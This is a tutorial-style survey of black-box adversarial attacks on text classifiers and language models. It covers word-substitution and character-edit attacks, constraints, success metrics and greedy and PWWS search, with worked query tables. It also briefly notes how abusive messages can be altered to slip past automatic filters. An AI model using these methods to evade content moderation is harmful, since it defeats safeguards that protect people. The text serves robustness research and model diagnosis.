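# Black-box adversarial examples as a way of finding failure modes in language models and text classifiers

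## What black-box adversarial examples are and what they can show

A black-box adversarial example is a text that a tester has altered so that its correct answer stays the same but the model's answer becomes wrong. "Black-box" means that the tester found it by sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs, without seeing its parameters. Research on adversarial examples began with image classifiers in 2013 and reached neural text models with Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). Jia and Liang worried that a model can get a good average score by relying on superficial patterns that work on most test items. Testers can alter texts to find items where those patterns fail.

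*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a classifier that labelled whether one sentence made a second true ("entailment"), made it false ("contradiction"), or left the matter open. The first sentence was "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line." The second was "A runner wants to head for the finish line." The classifier correctly labelled the pair "entailment" with 86% confidence. A genetic algorithm, a search that builds new edits from the more promising earlier ones, then changed "runner" to "racer" in the second sentence, and the classifier's label changed to "contradiction" with 43% confidence.

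So the classifier's answer on this pair depended on a choice of word that should not matter, and discovering this did not require looking inside the model. The classifier got 83% of its test set right, close to the best results in 2018, although it represented each sentence as just the sum of its word vectors.

The pair does not show that the classifier mishandles "racer" in other sentences, or synonyms in general. It also gives no error rate, because the search looked for exactly this kind of edit and stopped when it found one. The confidence is low too, since 43% can be the highest score when there are three labels. One flipped answer is a reason to investigate further, but it takes much more evidence to establish a failure mode, meaning a describable condition on inputs under which a model errs repeatedly.

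### A formal definition

Call the model under test f (many papers say "victim" or "target" model). Take an input x with correct label y, and suppose the model gets it right, so f(x) = y. An edited text x′ is an adversarial example when all of these hold:

- x′ passes every constraint, a constraint being an automatic test that compares x′ with x;
- the correct label of x′ is still y;
- f(x′) ≠ y.

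The usual constraint is a minimum similarity. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) requires Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, where Sim is a computed similarity score and ε is a threshold that the tester picks. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) also limits the share of words changed and the number of queries (inputs sent to the model under test). The "racer" edit changes one word in nine, or 11%, which is below the 25% limit that Alzantot's group used on this task.

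A program can check the first and third conditions but not the second. Most formal definitions leave the second out and use the constraints as a proxy for it. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) define success as reaching a goal, such as any wrong label, while satisfying a list of constraints. They point out that even a perfect guarantee of unchanged meaning would not always be enough. For example, if the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. An example is valid if people judge that the original correct answer still applies to the edited text. How many published examples are valid is disputed.

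The tester can also run a targeted search, which looks for one particular wrong label rather than any wrong label. Alzantot's group did this on sentence pairs, accepting only flips from entailment to contradiction or the reverse. When there are only two labels, each input has only one wrong label, so targeted and untargeted searches are the same.

### The two usual tasks

Most experiments use sentiment classification or natural language inference. Both have short inputs and few labels, so a wrong answer is easy to recognise.

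A sentiment classifier labels a text, typically a film or restaurant review, as positive or negative, or sometimes neutral. Alzantot and colleagues took a review that complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot", replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", and made two milder changes elsewhere. Their classifier's label changed from negative, with 78% confidence, to positive, with 60% confidence.

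The runner example is a case of natural language inference, also called textual entailment. The first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. Much of the data for this task comes from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Workers saw a photo caption and were asked to write three new ones: one definitely true of the same photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradiction). For "Two dogs are running through a field", the paper's examples were, in that order, animals being outdoors, puppies running to catch a stick, and pets sitting on a couch.

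That wording helps in judging the "racer" pair. Someone striving for a finish line is presumably racing, so entailment still looks right. A very literal reader might choose neutral, because the runner could be training alone. In that case the correct label has changed, and the pair is no longer a valid example in the strict sense. The classifier's answer is still wrong, because neither reading makes the second sentence definitely false.

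Bowman's group collected five judgements on each of about 57,000 sentence pairs. All five agreed on only 58% of the pairs, though at least three agreed on 98%. The correct answer for some pairs is therefore disputable before any editing, and a tester who starts from unanimous pairs will have fewer disputes later about what the correct answer is.

### What the tester can see

How a search works depends mostly on what the model returns.

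A tester with gradient access, also called white-box access, has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to the input would move the output furthest towards an error. Any other kind of access is a form of black-box access.

Score access means that the model returns a probability for each label. If an edit lowers the probability of the correct label from 86% to 60%, the tester knows that the edit is worth building on, even though the model's answer has not changed. The tester can also find the words that the answer depends on by deleting words one at a time and watching the probability.

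Under label-only access, also called hard-label, the model returns only its final answer. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) explains that this makes the search difficult because most small edits leave the output unchanged, giving no sign of whether the search is getting closer to a successful attack. The setting matters because, as *TextDecepter* (2020) observes, a model's owner can easily hide its scores.

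A tester who cannot query the model before the attempt has to rely on transfer, which means building the example on another model and hoping that it also works on the target. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses a strict version of transfer, with a surrogate model trained on different data and a single attempt per text. Chen, Xiao and Liang transfer the order in which to run several search methods. They choose the order using a local BERT classifier (BERT is a pretrained text model that Google released in 2018), then reuse it on other models, including large language models. The search still produces new texts each time and queries the model under test.

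Papers do not use these names consistently. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) notes that some people call score access "grey-box". In *destroR* (2025), Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues call an attack of their own grey-box and TextFooler, from Jin's group, black-box, although both attacks rank words by querying the model. It is safer to classify an attack by what the model returned than by the attack's label.

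### Why words are harder to change than pixels

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reproduces the standard image example, in which a classifier labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner after a little carefully chosen noise is added. The attack works because an image is a grid of numbers, and a tester can change thousands of them by amounts too small to notice. Since the photograph looks the same to a person, the correct label is still "pig", and nobody needs to check it.

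Text can't be changed in such small steps. For example, no word is a hundredth of the way from "runner" to "racer". Neural models turn words into vectors of continuous numbers, which can be changed slightly, but Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that the changed vector generally doesn't correspond to any word. Every real edit replaces one symbol with another, and readers can see it.

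A small edit can change the meaning of a text a lot, as inserting "not" does, or it can look like a typing error. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the full stop at the end of a hypothesis with the letter "g", so that it ended in "peopleg". A BERT classifier then changed its prediction from entailment, with 92% confidence, to neutral, with 58%. Their trained attacker reduced the accuracy of such classifiers to about 2% within 20 queries per text, which shows that the weakness still exists in 2026. The 20 queries don't include those used to train the attacker.

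Readers can see every edit to a text except swaps between characters that look identical on screen but have different underlying codes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) cites work that exploits these characters. For ordinary word changes, a tester has to argue that the correct answer is still the same, whereas for images the size of the change is enough to establish this.

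### Security testing and diagnosis

Research on adversarial examples often has goals other than security, even though it uses the terms "attacker" and "victim". *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that much of the early work grew from the observation that small changes to an input cause large mistakes, with no attacker in mind, and argues that a study's goal should determine how researchers conduct it.

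*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) applies the point to text. Someone trying to get an abusive message past an automatic filter needs the message to get through and the abuse to remain readable, without making hundreds of queries. Whether the result looks natural is secondary, so they can just break up a word with a space or add some friendly words at the end. Because the filter returns only "pass" or "reject", a method that needs probabilities is unrealistic for this purpose.

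An adversarial example used to diagnose a model should be something a user might plausibly write. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, argue that unnatural examples give little insight into how a model decides, because the model is unlikely to receive them in use. A diagnostic example should also differ from the original in as few respects as possible, so that it is easier to tell which change caused the failure.

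By these standards, "racer" is a poor attack because nobody gains anything from it, but a good diagnostic example because it changes one ordinary word. The broken-up insult is a good attack because it gets past the filter, but a poor diagnostic example if the writer has also added friendly words, because the tester can't tell which change fooled the filter. Attacks and diagnostic tests can also differ in access, since a tester with the owner's cooperation can use the scores even if the public will never see them.

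### Oversensitivity and overstability

In the runner example, the model changed its answer even though the meaning relevant to the task had not changed. This fault is called oversensitivity. The opposite fault is overstability, where the model keeps its answer even though that meaning has changed.

*Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) tests whether models change their responses when they shouldn't (over-sensitivity) and fail to change them when they should (over-stability). The "Should-Not-Change" edits include paraphrases ("She bought a bike" to "She purchased a bicycle") and swapped neighbouring words. The "Should-Change" edits add a negation or substitute an opposite, such as "uninstall" for "install". An assistant that still brings coffee when a customer says "I don't want some coffee" has ignored the negation.

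One of their systems, trained on technical-support chats, had both faults. They scored its replies by how closely the technical verbs matched those in the original human reply. The score was a low 5.94 on unedited inputs and fell to 4.25 when a neural network paraphrased the input. Adding a negation should have moved the replies away from the original one, but the score rose slightly, to 6.06.

Jia and Liang found overstability less directly, by adding a sentence to the end of a paragraph about the quarterback Peyton Manning. The paragraph also mentioned that an earlier quarterback, John Elway, had won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The added sentence said that a quarterback named Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model changed its answer from Elway to Dean. The correct answer was still Elway, so the case fits the formal definition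 above. But the underlying fault is that the model treated a sentence about a different number and a different game as if it answered the question. Across sixteen published systems, sentences of this kind cut the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 75 to 36.

Most of the drop in score did not depend on querying the model. On the four systems studied most closely, adding one randomly chosen sentence, with no queries, lowered the average score from about 76 to 43. Trying several sentences on the model and keeping the one that lowered the score most brought the average down to 31.

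Testing only for oversensitivity can be badly misleading, because a model that doesn't use its input will pass any paraphrase test. Niu and Bansal found that none of their edits from the technical-support task disrupted a second dialogue system. Further tests with random words showed that the system used none of the language except the names of the entities mentioned.

### Two basic measures

Suppose a tester has 100 inputs. The model answers 90 correctly, and the search then finds an edit that flips 63 of those 90.

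The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the search succeeds. Testers normally attack only inputs that the model first got right. If a model gets 90 of 100 inputs right and the search succeeds on 63 of those 90, the success rate is 63/90, or 70%. After-attack accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still answers correctly, which here is (90 − 63)/100, or 27%. It equals A × (1 − S), where A is the original accuracy and S is the success rate, so in this example it is 0.9 × 0.3.

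The two can rank models differently. Let a weaker model B face the same test:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the search | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Flipped by the search | 63 | 36 |
| Attack success rate | 70% | 60% |
| After-attack accuracy | 27% | 24% |

Model B ends with fewer correct answers, even though its lower attack success rate makes it look more robust. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the model's original accuracy.

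In 2019, Jin and colleagues reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, which implies an attack success rate of about 87%. On the same data, the accuracy of an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes words in sequence, fell from 80.7% to 3.1%, a success rate of about 96%. In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues reported a success rate of 54.2% for the strongest of five attacks on Bangla sentiment classifiers. The two studies used different languages and constraints, so the lower rate is not evidence that classifiers have become harder to fool.

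Both measures can overstate or understate a model's weakness. They count every edit that passes the automatic constraints, including edits after which a person would give a different label, and this makes the model look worse than it is. They also count a text as safe whenever the search fails, though a longer search might have succeeded. Alzantot and colleagues flipped 97% of their film reviews but only 70% of their sentence pairs, and they attributed the gap to text length. The hypotheses averaged nine words, so a 25% limit on changed words allowed only two changes. The gap is therefore poor evidence that the inference classifier was more robust.

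## Deciding which changes to the text are allowed

Before sending any queries, a tester has to choose which kinds of edit the search may make and which edited texts to reject. These choices define the search space, which is the set of texts the allowed edits can produce, minus the rejected ones. The success rate therefore depends on the tester's rules as well as on the model. For example, Alzantot's group let the search change only two words in a typical hypothesis, and they expected a looser limit to flip more answers and produce worse texts.

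### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe a Python package that builds every attack from four parts:

- The goal function defines success, such as any wrong label or one particular wrong label.
- The transformation generates candidate edits.
- The constraints reject candidates that differ too much from the original or look ungrammatical.
- The search method selects which candidates to send to the model under test and which to build on.

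In one example, a BERT classifier labelled the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. TextFooler replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", and the label changed to negative with 100% confidence. The goal was to produce any wrong label. The transformation replaced a word with one of its neighbours in a set of word vectors, and the constraints compared the two words, their parts of speech and the two whole sentences. The search started with the words that most affected the classifier's score.

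Separating the parts lets a tester change one and hold the other three fixed. Published attacks often differ in several parts at once, which makes it hard to tell why one attack succeeds more often than another.

### Where candidate edits come from

TextFooler and Alzantot's attack find substitute words using word vectors, which place words used in similar contexts close together. Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms because opposites also occur in similar contexts. In GloVe, a widely used set, the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west", and the neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

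Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, correct this by adjusting existing vectors with 31,828 pairs of synonyms and 12,802 pairs of antonyms. Let d be the distance between two words, defined as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Counter-fitting moves the vectors so as to minimise the sum of three penalties:

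- max(0, 1 − d) for each antonym pair, which pushes the two words apart until they are at right angles;
- d for each synonym pair, which pulls the two words together;
- max(0, d − d₀) for each pair of words that started as close neighbours at distance d₀, which stops them from drifting apart.

Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "east" are "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly", and the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Most of these are good substitutes, but "overpriced" implies that the price is too high, and "afford" is a verb.

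Substitutions chosen with counter-fitted vectors typically go wrong because each word has a single vector, whatever it means in the sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example of "The restaurant service was poor", where "poor" might become "broke". Such errors add up when the search changes many words. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, reprint a news item in which TextFooler changed "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date" to "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline" and, later in the text, "manned rocket" to "desolate bomb".

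WordNet, a hand-compiled database of English words, lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" has the synonym "commend". Another sense, as in recommending that people not travel, has the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". PWWS, an attack from 2019, pools the synonyms of all senses, so it can produce "I highly urge it". One of its outputs changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos" and replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a description of a scientist analysing a man's blood.

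Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word replacements that PWWS made in news texts. About 20% were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text, while 75% were synonyms of the word in a different sense. A program identified the senses, so these shares are approximate, but the gap is large. Identifying the intended sense before looking up synonyms would prevent many of these errors.

HowNet is a database that describes Chinese and English words by sememes, which are basic units of meaning. An attack can swap two words if they have the same sememes and part of speech. This gives more candidates than a list of synonyms, but words can share a description without meaning the same thing. If the entries for "apple" and "pear" recorded only that each is a fruit, the attack could swap them. The swap would rarely change whether a restaurant review is positive, but it could easily turn an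 entailment between two sentences into a contradiction.

Masked language models such as BERT learn to predict hidden words from the words around them, so their predictions usually fit the sentence. BAE uses BERT's most likely predictions to replace a word or insert a new one next to it. The typical error is a fluent word with the wrong meaning. For example, BERT may predict "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good". A smaller error is a change of degree, as when BAE changed a review's "Our server was great" to "Our server was decent", which is still positive but much weaker.

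BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible while BERT predicts replacements, which favours words closer to the original. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) explain in *BERT-ATTACK* that if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. For sentiment tasks, they still had to remove antonyms with a dictionary, because BERT does not separate them from synonyms.

Chiang and Lee counted how many of the 30 candidates for each replaced word were WordNet synonyms in the right sense. The average was 0.22 for counter-fitted vectors, 0.14 for BERT with the word visible and 0.08 for BERT with it hidden. These counts probably understate the number of usable candidates, since a word can be an acceptable substitute without being a WordNet synonym, and nobody rated the other candidates. But the lists in their paper are mostly unrelated words. For "Team" in the spaceflight headline, the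 candidates from counter-fitted vectors included "Squad" but also "Appliance", "Chore" and "Computer".

Character edits imitate typing errors. DeepWordBug inserts, deletes or replaces a character, or swaps two neighbouring ones, so "terrible" might become "terribel". TextBugger uses similar edits, along with lookalike characters and a few word substitutes. Readers can usually recover the intended word, but some edits produce a different word, such as "fiend" from "friend". TextAttack also supports replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, which is closer to the errors users make.

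Back-translation rewrites a whole sentence by translating it into another language and back. Ahmed and colleagues did this with Bangla texts, using English as the intermediate language, and also tried a model trained to paraphrase. The typical error in back-translation is the loss of a detail. For example, Bangla pronouns do not mark gender, so an English text translated into Bangla and back can end up with "he" in place of "she".

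In Ahmed's tests, word swaps flipped more answers than these rewrites did. But the rewriting attacks made only one new version of each text, while the word-swap attacks could try many, so the result is weak evidence that the classifiers handle paraphrases better than synonyms.

A tester can also ask a large language model to rewrite the text in a specified way, such as in a more formal tone or with the clauses reordered, and can request as many versions as the query budget allows. A rewrite may change the strength of a claim, for example by turning "not bad" into "good". It may also change the wording, order and tone together, in which case the tester cannot tell from a wrong answer which change caused it.

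### What automatic constraints catch and miss

The table lists TextAttack's settings for six attacks and Chiang and Lee's settings for TextFooler. A sentence encoder is a model that turns a text into a single vector. "Sentence similarity" is the cosine between the encoder's vectors for the two texts being compared.

| Attack | Source of edits | Main constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Alzantot's genetic attack | 8 nearest counter-fitted vectors | Word distance at most 0.5; language-model filter; at most 20% of words changed |
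| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted vectors | Word similarity at least 0.5; sentence similarity at least 0.878; part of speech |
| PWWS | WordNet | No similarity or grammar check |
| Particle swarm attack | HowNet | No similarity or grammar check |
| BERT-Attack | 48 BERT predictions | Sentence similarity at least 0.2; at most 40% of words changed |
| BAE | 50 BERT predictions | Sentence similarity at least 0.936; part of speech |
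| DeepWordBug | Character edits | At most 30 character edits |

The name of an attack is not enough to identify its search space, because software settings can differ from those in the original paper. In the original papers, Jin and colleagues required a word similarity of 0.7 for TextFooler, and Garg and Ramakrishnan required a sentence similarity of 0.8 for BAE.

A limit on word-vector distance removes antonyms and unrelated words fairly well, but not synonyms for a different sense of the word. Chiang and Lee tested how well vector similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other substitutes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Vector similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms, 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms and 0.43 against other forms of the same word. The last score is below chance because a form such as "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than a real synonym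 is. A stricter threshold can therefore remove good synonyms while keeping ungrammatical verb forms.

Sentence encoders are worse at detecting opposites. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news texts and used the Universal Sentence Encoder to measure how similar the results were to the originals. TextAttack's versions of TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE use the same encoder. Texts with antonyms scored about as high as texts with synonyms. Even when the replacements were random common words, the average similarity was roughly 0.80 or more, and the minimum similarity required in attacks is often around 0.85 or lower. Two texts that share most of their words get similar vectors, even if the remaining words reverse the meaning.

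If a constraint compares each new version of a text only with the previous one, a series of small changes can pass and add up to a large one. TextAttack has a setting that compares every version with the original instead.

A part-of-speech check requires a substitute to be the same kind of word as the original. It can reject "recommendation" as a replacement for "recommend", but not "bad" for "good", since both are adjectives. Some versions let nouns and verbs replace each other, which allows more errors.

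A language-model score measures how likely a word is in its context. Alzantot and colleagues used this score to rank up to eight neighbours of each word and kept the best four. This helps rule out "broke" as a replacement in a sentence about restaurant service. But it cannot ensure that the correct label stays the same, because "the food was bad" is as ordinary a sentence as "the food was good".

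Grammar checkers miss many errors too. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool, an open-source checker, had found no mistakes, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. A stricter version of TextFooler, which uses LanguageTool and very high similarity thresholds, often makes this kind of edit, such as changing "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". The search keeps any edit that changes the model's answer and passes the checks, so mistakes that the checks miss will be common in its output.

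A cap on the percentage of words changed keeps most of the original text in place, but it counts every word equally. Changing "million" to "billion" in a long news story alters a fact while using almost none of the cap. A percentage cap also lets a search change many words in a long text. DeepWordBug's fixed limit of 30 character edits is loose for short texts, since it is enough to misspell every word in a 20-word review.

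Testers can also protect parts of the input before the search begins. TextAttack's versions of these attacks don't edit very common words such as "the" or edit the same word twice. For inference tasks, they can restrict edits to the hypothesis.

### How many texts the rules allow

If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, then each word has T + 1 options, because it can also stay as it is. The choices are independent, so there are (T + 1)^W − 1 edited texts, excluding the original.

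The hypothesis from the runner example, "A runner wants to head for the finish line", has nine words. If each word has eight substitutes, there are 9⁹ − 1 = 387,420,488 edited versions. Protecting "a", "to", "for" and "the" leaves five words that can change, and 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 versions.

Allowing at most two changed words reduces the number much further. There are 5 × 8 = 40 versions with one change. There are 10 ways to choose two of the five words and 8 × 8 = 64 ways to replace them, which gives 640 versions with two changes, or 680 in total. If a language model filters the substitutes and keeps only four for each word, 180 versions remain, and a tester could send all of them to the model being tested.

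Trying every version soon becomes impossible for longer texts. A text with twenty editable words and eight substitutes for each has about 12 quintillion versions, so the tester needs a search method that tries only a small share of them.

### How far the space alone moves the result

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran the same searches in three spaces, all of which required matching parts of speech. The table shows the attack success rates on Yelp reviews for one of these searches, a greedy search that repeatedly makes the single most damaging edit. BERTScore measures the similarity of two texts by comparing their words using BERT's vectors.

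| Source of substitutes | Other constraints | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | Word similarity and BERTScore at least 0.9 | 39.5% | 53.0% |
| HowNet | BERTScore at least 0.9 | 93.2% | 98.2% |
| WordNet | Sentence similarity at least 0.9 | 63.2% | 80.0% |

For the BERT classifier, switching from counter-fitted vectors to HowNet raised the attack success rate by almost 54 percentage points, with the same model and search method. Within any one search space, the best and worst search methods differed by at most about 24 points on this classifier.

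The experiment does not isolate the effect of the word source, because the constraints also differ. For example, only the counter-fitted space has a limit on word similarity, and that limit is strict. The higher rate also does not show that HowNet is better at finding real errors, because a larger space contains more texts that fool the model but may also contain more texts whose correct label has changed.

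These differences make comparisons between papers unreliable. In every row, BERT was harder to fool than the LSTM. But if one paper tested BERT with HowNet and another tested the LSTM with counter-fitted vectors, BERT would look far weaker, at 93.2% against 53.0%.

Some attacks still place few limits on changes to the text. In 2025, *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* used WordNet substitutes with no cap on the number of words changed. A standard greedy attack flipped 67% of a Llama 3 classifier's correct answers on news texts, changing an average of 28% of the words. Nobody checked whether the edited texts kept their correct labels, so it is unclear how many of the flipped answers were wrong. Taking substitutes from BERT instead of WordNet did not significantly improve the attack.

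### Which choices suit diagnosis

A tester who wants to understand a model's errors should usually start with a small set of allowed changes, ideally replacements of a single word. WordNet is a reasonable source of synonyms if the tester first selects the right sense of the word and then reads through the candidates. For short texts, the tester can then query the model on every allowed version. This can establish that no allowed change alters the model's answer, which a search that stops early can't do.

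It also helps to test synonyms, misspellings and paraphrases separately. A search that mixes them, as TextBugger does with character edits and word substitutes, may stop at an easy misspelling before it reaches a more interesting synonym. Back-translation and language-model rewrites can reveal problems with sentence structure that word swaps cannot. When a rewrite changes the model's answer, the tester can undo the edits one at a time to find the one responsible.

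The constraints should fit the task. For sentiment, the tester should not replace a word with an antonym or with a word that weakens or strengthens the opinion. For inference, even a small change of category or quantity can alter the correct label, so the tester should not change names, numbers or words such as "all" and "some".

Chiang and Lee recommend testing the constraints before relying on them. A tester can write a few dozen acceptable edits and a few dozen unacceptable ones, such as changing "good" to "bad" or "million" to "billion", and see which ones pass. If no threshold separates the two groups, people will have to check the texts that the search finds.

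## Searching for a change that flips the prediction

A long review can have quintillions of acceptable versions, but a tester can usually send the model only a few hundred or a few thousand of them. If the model returns probabilities, a search can use them to decide which versions to try next. Yoo and colleagues give each edited text x′ the score

score(x′) = 1 − P(y | x′),

where y is the correct label and P(y | x′) is the probability that the model assigns to it. The score rises as the model becomes less sure of the correct answer. With two labels, the answer flips when the score passes 0.5. With three, it flips somewhere between 0.5 and 0.67, depending on how the model divides the remaining probability between the two wrong labels. A targeted search uses the probability of the chosen wrong label as its score instead.

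To illustrate the main search methods, suppose a sentiment classifier labels the review "A dull plot with a weak ending" negative, with probability 0.90. The search may not change "a" or "with", and each of the other four words has three acceptable substitutes. That gives 4⁴ − 1 = 255 edited versions. A tester could try them all, but the same methods also work on texts with too many versions to try.

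### Greedy search with word ranking

A greedy search makes the best change it can find, keeps it, and then looks for another. Ranking the words first reduces the number of places to look. TextFooler works like this:

1. Send the original text and record the probability of the correct label.
2. Delete each word in turn, send the shortened text, and record how far the probability falls.
3. Take the word with the largest fall and try each acceptable substitute for it.
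4. If a substitute changes the answer, stop. Otherwise, keep the substitute that lowers the probability most and repeat step 3 with the next word.

For the invented review, the search might send these texts:

| Query | Text sent to the classifier | P(negative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dull plot with a weak ending | 0.90 |
| 2 | A plot with a weak ending | 0.62 |
| 3 | A dull with a weak ending | 0.88 |
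| 4 | A dull plot with a ending | 0.71 |
| 5 | A dull plot with a weak | 0.89 |
| 6 | A slow plot with a weak ending | 0.58 |
| 7 | A dreary plot with a weak ending | 0.61 |
| 8 | A tedious plot with a weak ending | 0.84 |
| 9 | A slow plot with a feeble ending | 0.47 |
| 10 | A slow plot with a flimsy ending | 0.52 |
| 11 | A slow plot with a poor ending | 0.60 |

Deleting "dull" lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.28, deleting "weak" lowers it by 0.19, and deleting "plot" or "ending" barely changes it. The search therefore starts with "dull". No substitute for "dull" flips the prediction, so the search replaces it with "slow" and moves on to "weak". Replacing "weak" with "feeble" then lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.47, and the classifier labels "A slow plot with a feeble ending" positive. The review is still clearly negative, so this is a valid adversarial example.

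The search used 1 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 11 queries and never tried a substitute for "plot" or "ending". TextFooler, as Jin and colleagues published it, also scores very common words before discarding them, which would add three queries here. If several substitutes flip the prediction, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, even if another would make the model more confident in the wrong label.

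Jin's group define the importance of a word w as

I(w) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without w).

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the word's importance is the fall in the probability of the correct label plus the increase in the probability of the new one. With only two labels, these amounts are equal, so the word's importance doubles.

A review really is less negative without the word "dull", and a good classifier should respond to that, so a large fall in the probability after deleting the word is not an error. The deletions only show which words to try replacing. Query 6 is suspicious because replacing "dull" with another critical word lowers the probability even more than deleting it does.

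The ranking can also miss words that matter. If a review says "terrible acting, terrible plot", deleting one "terrible" leaves the other, so the probability may barely change. Each word then looks unimportant even if the prediction depends on the pair. Deletion can also leave broken sentences such as "A dull with a weak ending", and the model's response to these may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary text. Some attacks instead replace the word with a marker for an unknown word, but Yoo and colleagues found that the two methods worked about equally well.

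The number of queries TextFooler needs grows roughly in line with the length of the text. Against BERT classifiers in 2019, it used an average of 60 queries on sentence pairs with eight-word hypotheses, 166 on film reviews of about 20 words, and 1,134 on reviews of about 215 words. TextFooler applies its constraints before querying the model, which reduces the queries for each word but can make the whole search longer. When Jin's group removed the sentence-similarity check, the average for the short film reviews fell from 166 queries to 131, because the search sooner found a change that flipped the prediction. Accuracy after the attack also fell, from 11.5% to 6.2%.

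Greedy ranking still works on some larger models. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, a greedy attack flipped 98% of a Llama 3 classifier's correct answers on long film reviews. The successful searches used about 430 queries on average and changed 7% of the words. The paper also tests a form of ranking that uses fewer queries by deleting whole sentences first and then ranking only the words in the sentence that matters most.

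### How PWWS orders the words

A word can have a large effect on the answer and still have no useful substitute. TextFooler detects this only after it reaches the word and tries the candidates. PWWS tries the candidates for every word first and uses the results to help set the order of replacement.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, calculate two numbers for each word wᵢ:

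- The saliency Sᵢ is the fall in the correct label's probability when a marker for an unknown word replaces wᵢ.
- The best gain ΔPᵢ is the largest fall that any substitute for wᵢ produces on its own.

They then rank the words by

Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ.

The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1 by dividing each exp(Sᵢ) by the sum of exp(S) over all the words. The search then replaces words in ranked order, each with its best substitute, until the prediction flips.

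In the invented review, the deletion results give saliencies of 0.28 for "dull", 0.19 for "weak", 0.02 for "plot" and 0.01 for "ending". The softmax turns these into weights of 0.29, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.22. Replacing "dull" with "slow" lowers the probability by 0.32. If replacing "weak" alone with "feeble" lowers it by 0.08, the scores are 0.29 × 0.32 = 0.093 for "dull" and 0.27 × 0.08 = 0.021 for "weak", so the order is the same as before. If the best substitute for "dull" had lowered the probability by only 0.03, PWWS would have started with "weak".

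The weights are nearly equal even though one saliency is 28 times another. Saliencies normally lie between 0 and 1, and the exponential of 1 is about 2.7, so one word's weight is normally at most 2.7 times another's. The order therefore depends mostly on which substitutes work.

PWWS needs more queries to set up. On the invented review it would use 18: one for the original, four for the saliencies, twelve for all the candidates and one for the final text with both changes. It also picks each substitute while the rest of the text is unchanged, even though the best substitute for a word can change when its neighbours do. TextFooler instead picks "feeble" after "slow" is already in place.

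In one PWWS example, a news item began "seoul allies calm on nuclear shock" and described South Korean experiments with uranium. Replacing just "nuclear" with "atomic" changed a classifier's label from science and technology (74% confidence) to world news (87%). The two words mean the same thing here, so the classifier was sensitive to the choice between them. But many readers would have called the original item world news, so the new label may not be an error.

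The original PWWS can also replace the name of a person, place or organisation with another of the same type that is common in texts with other labels. These swaps are grammatical but change the facts. TextAttack leaves this step out because the step requires the whole dataset and its correct labels in advance.

Researchers still regularly use PWWS and TextFooler as test attacks. *RTD-Guard* (2026) presents a method for detecting altered texts and tests it against four attacks, including these two.

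### How much the order matters

Jin and colleagues tested how much the ranking matters by having TextFooler change words in random order, while keeping the share of changed words the same. The results suggest that the ranking is essential. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was 68.3% after the random-order attack, compared with 11.5% when TextFooler used the ranking. On sentence pairs, it was 59.2%, compared with 4.0%.

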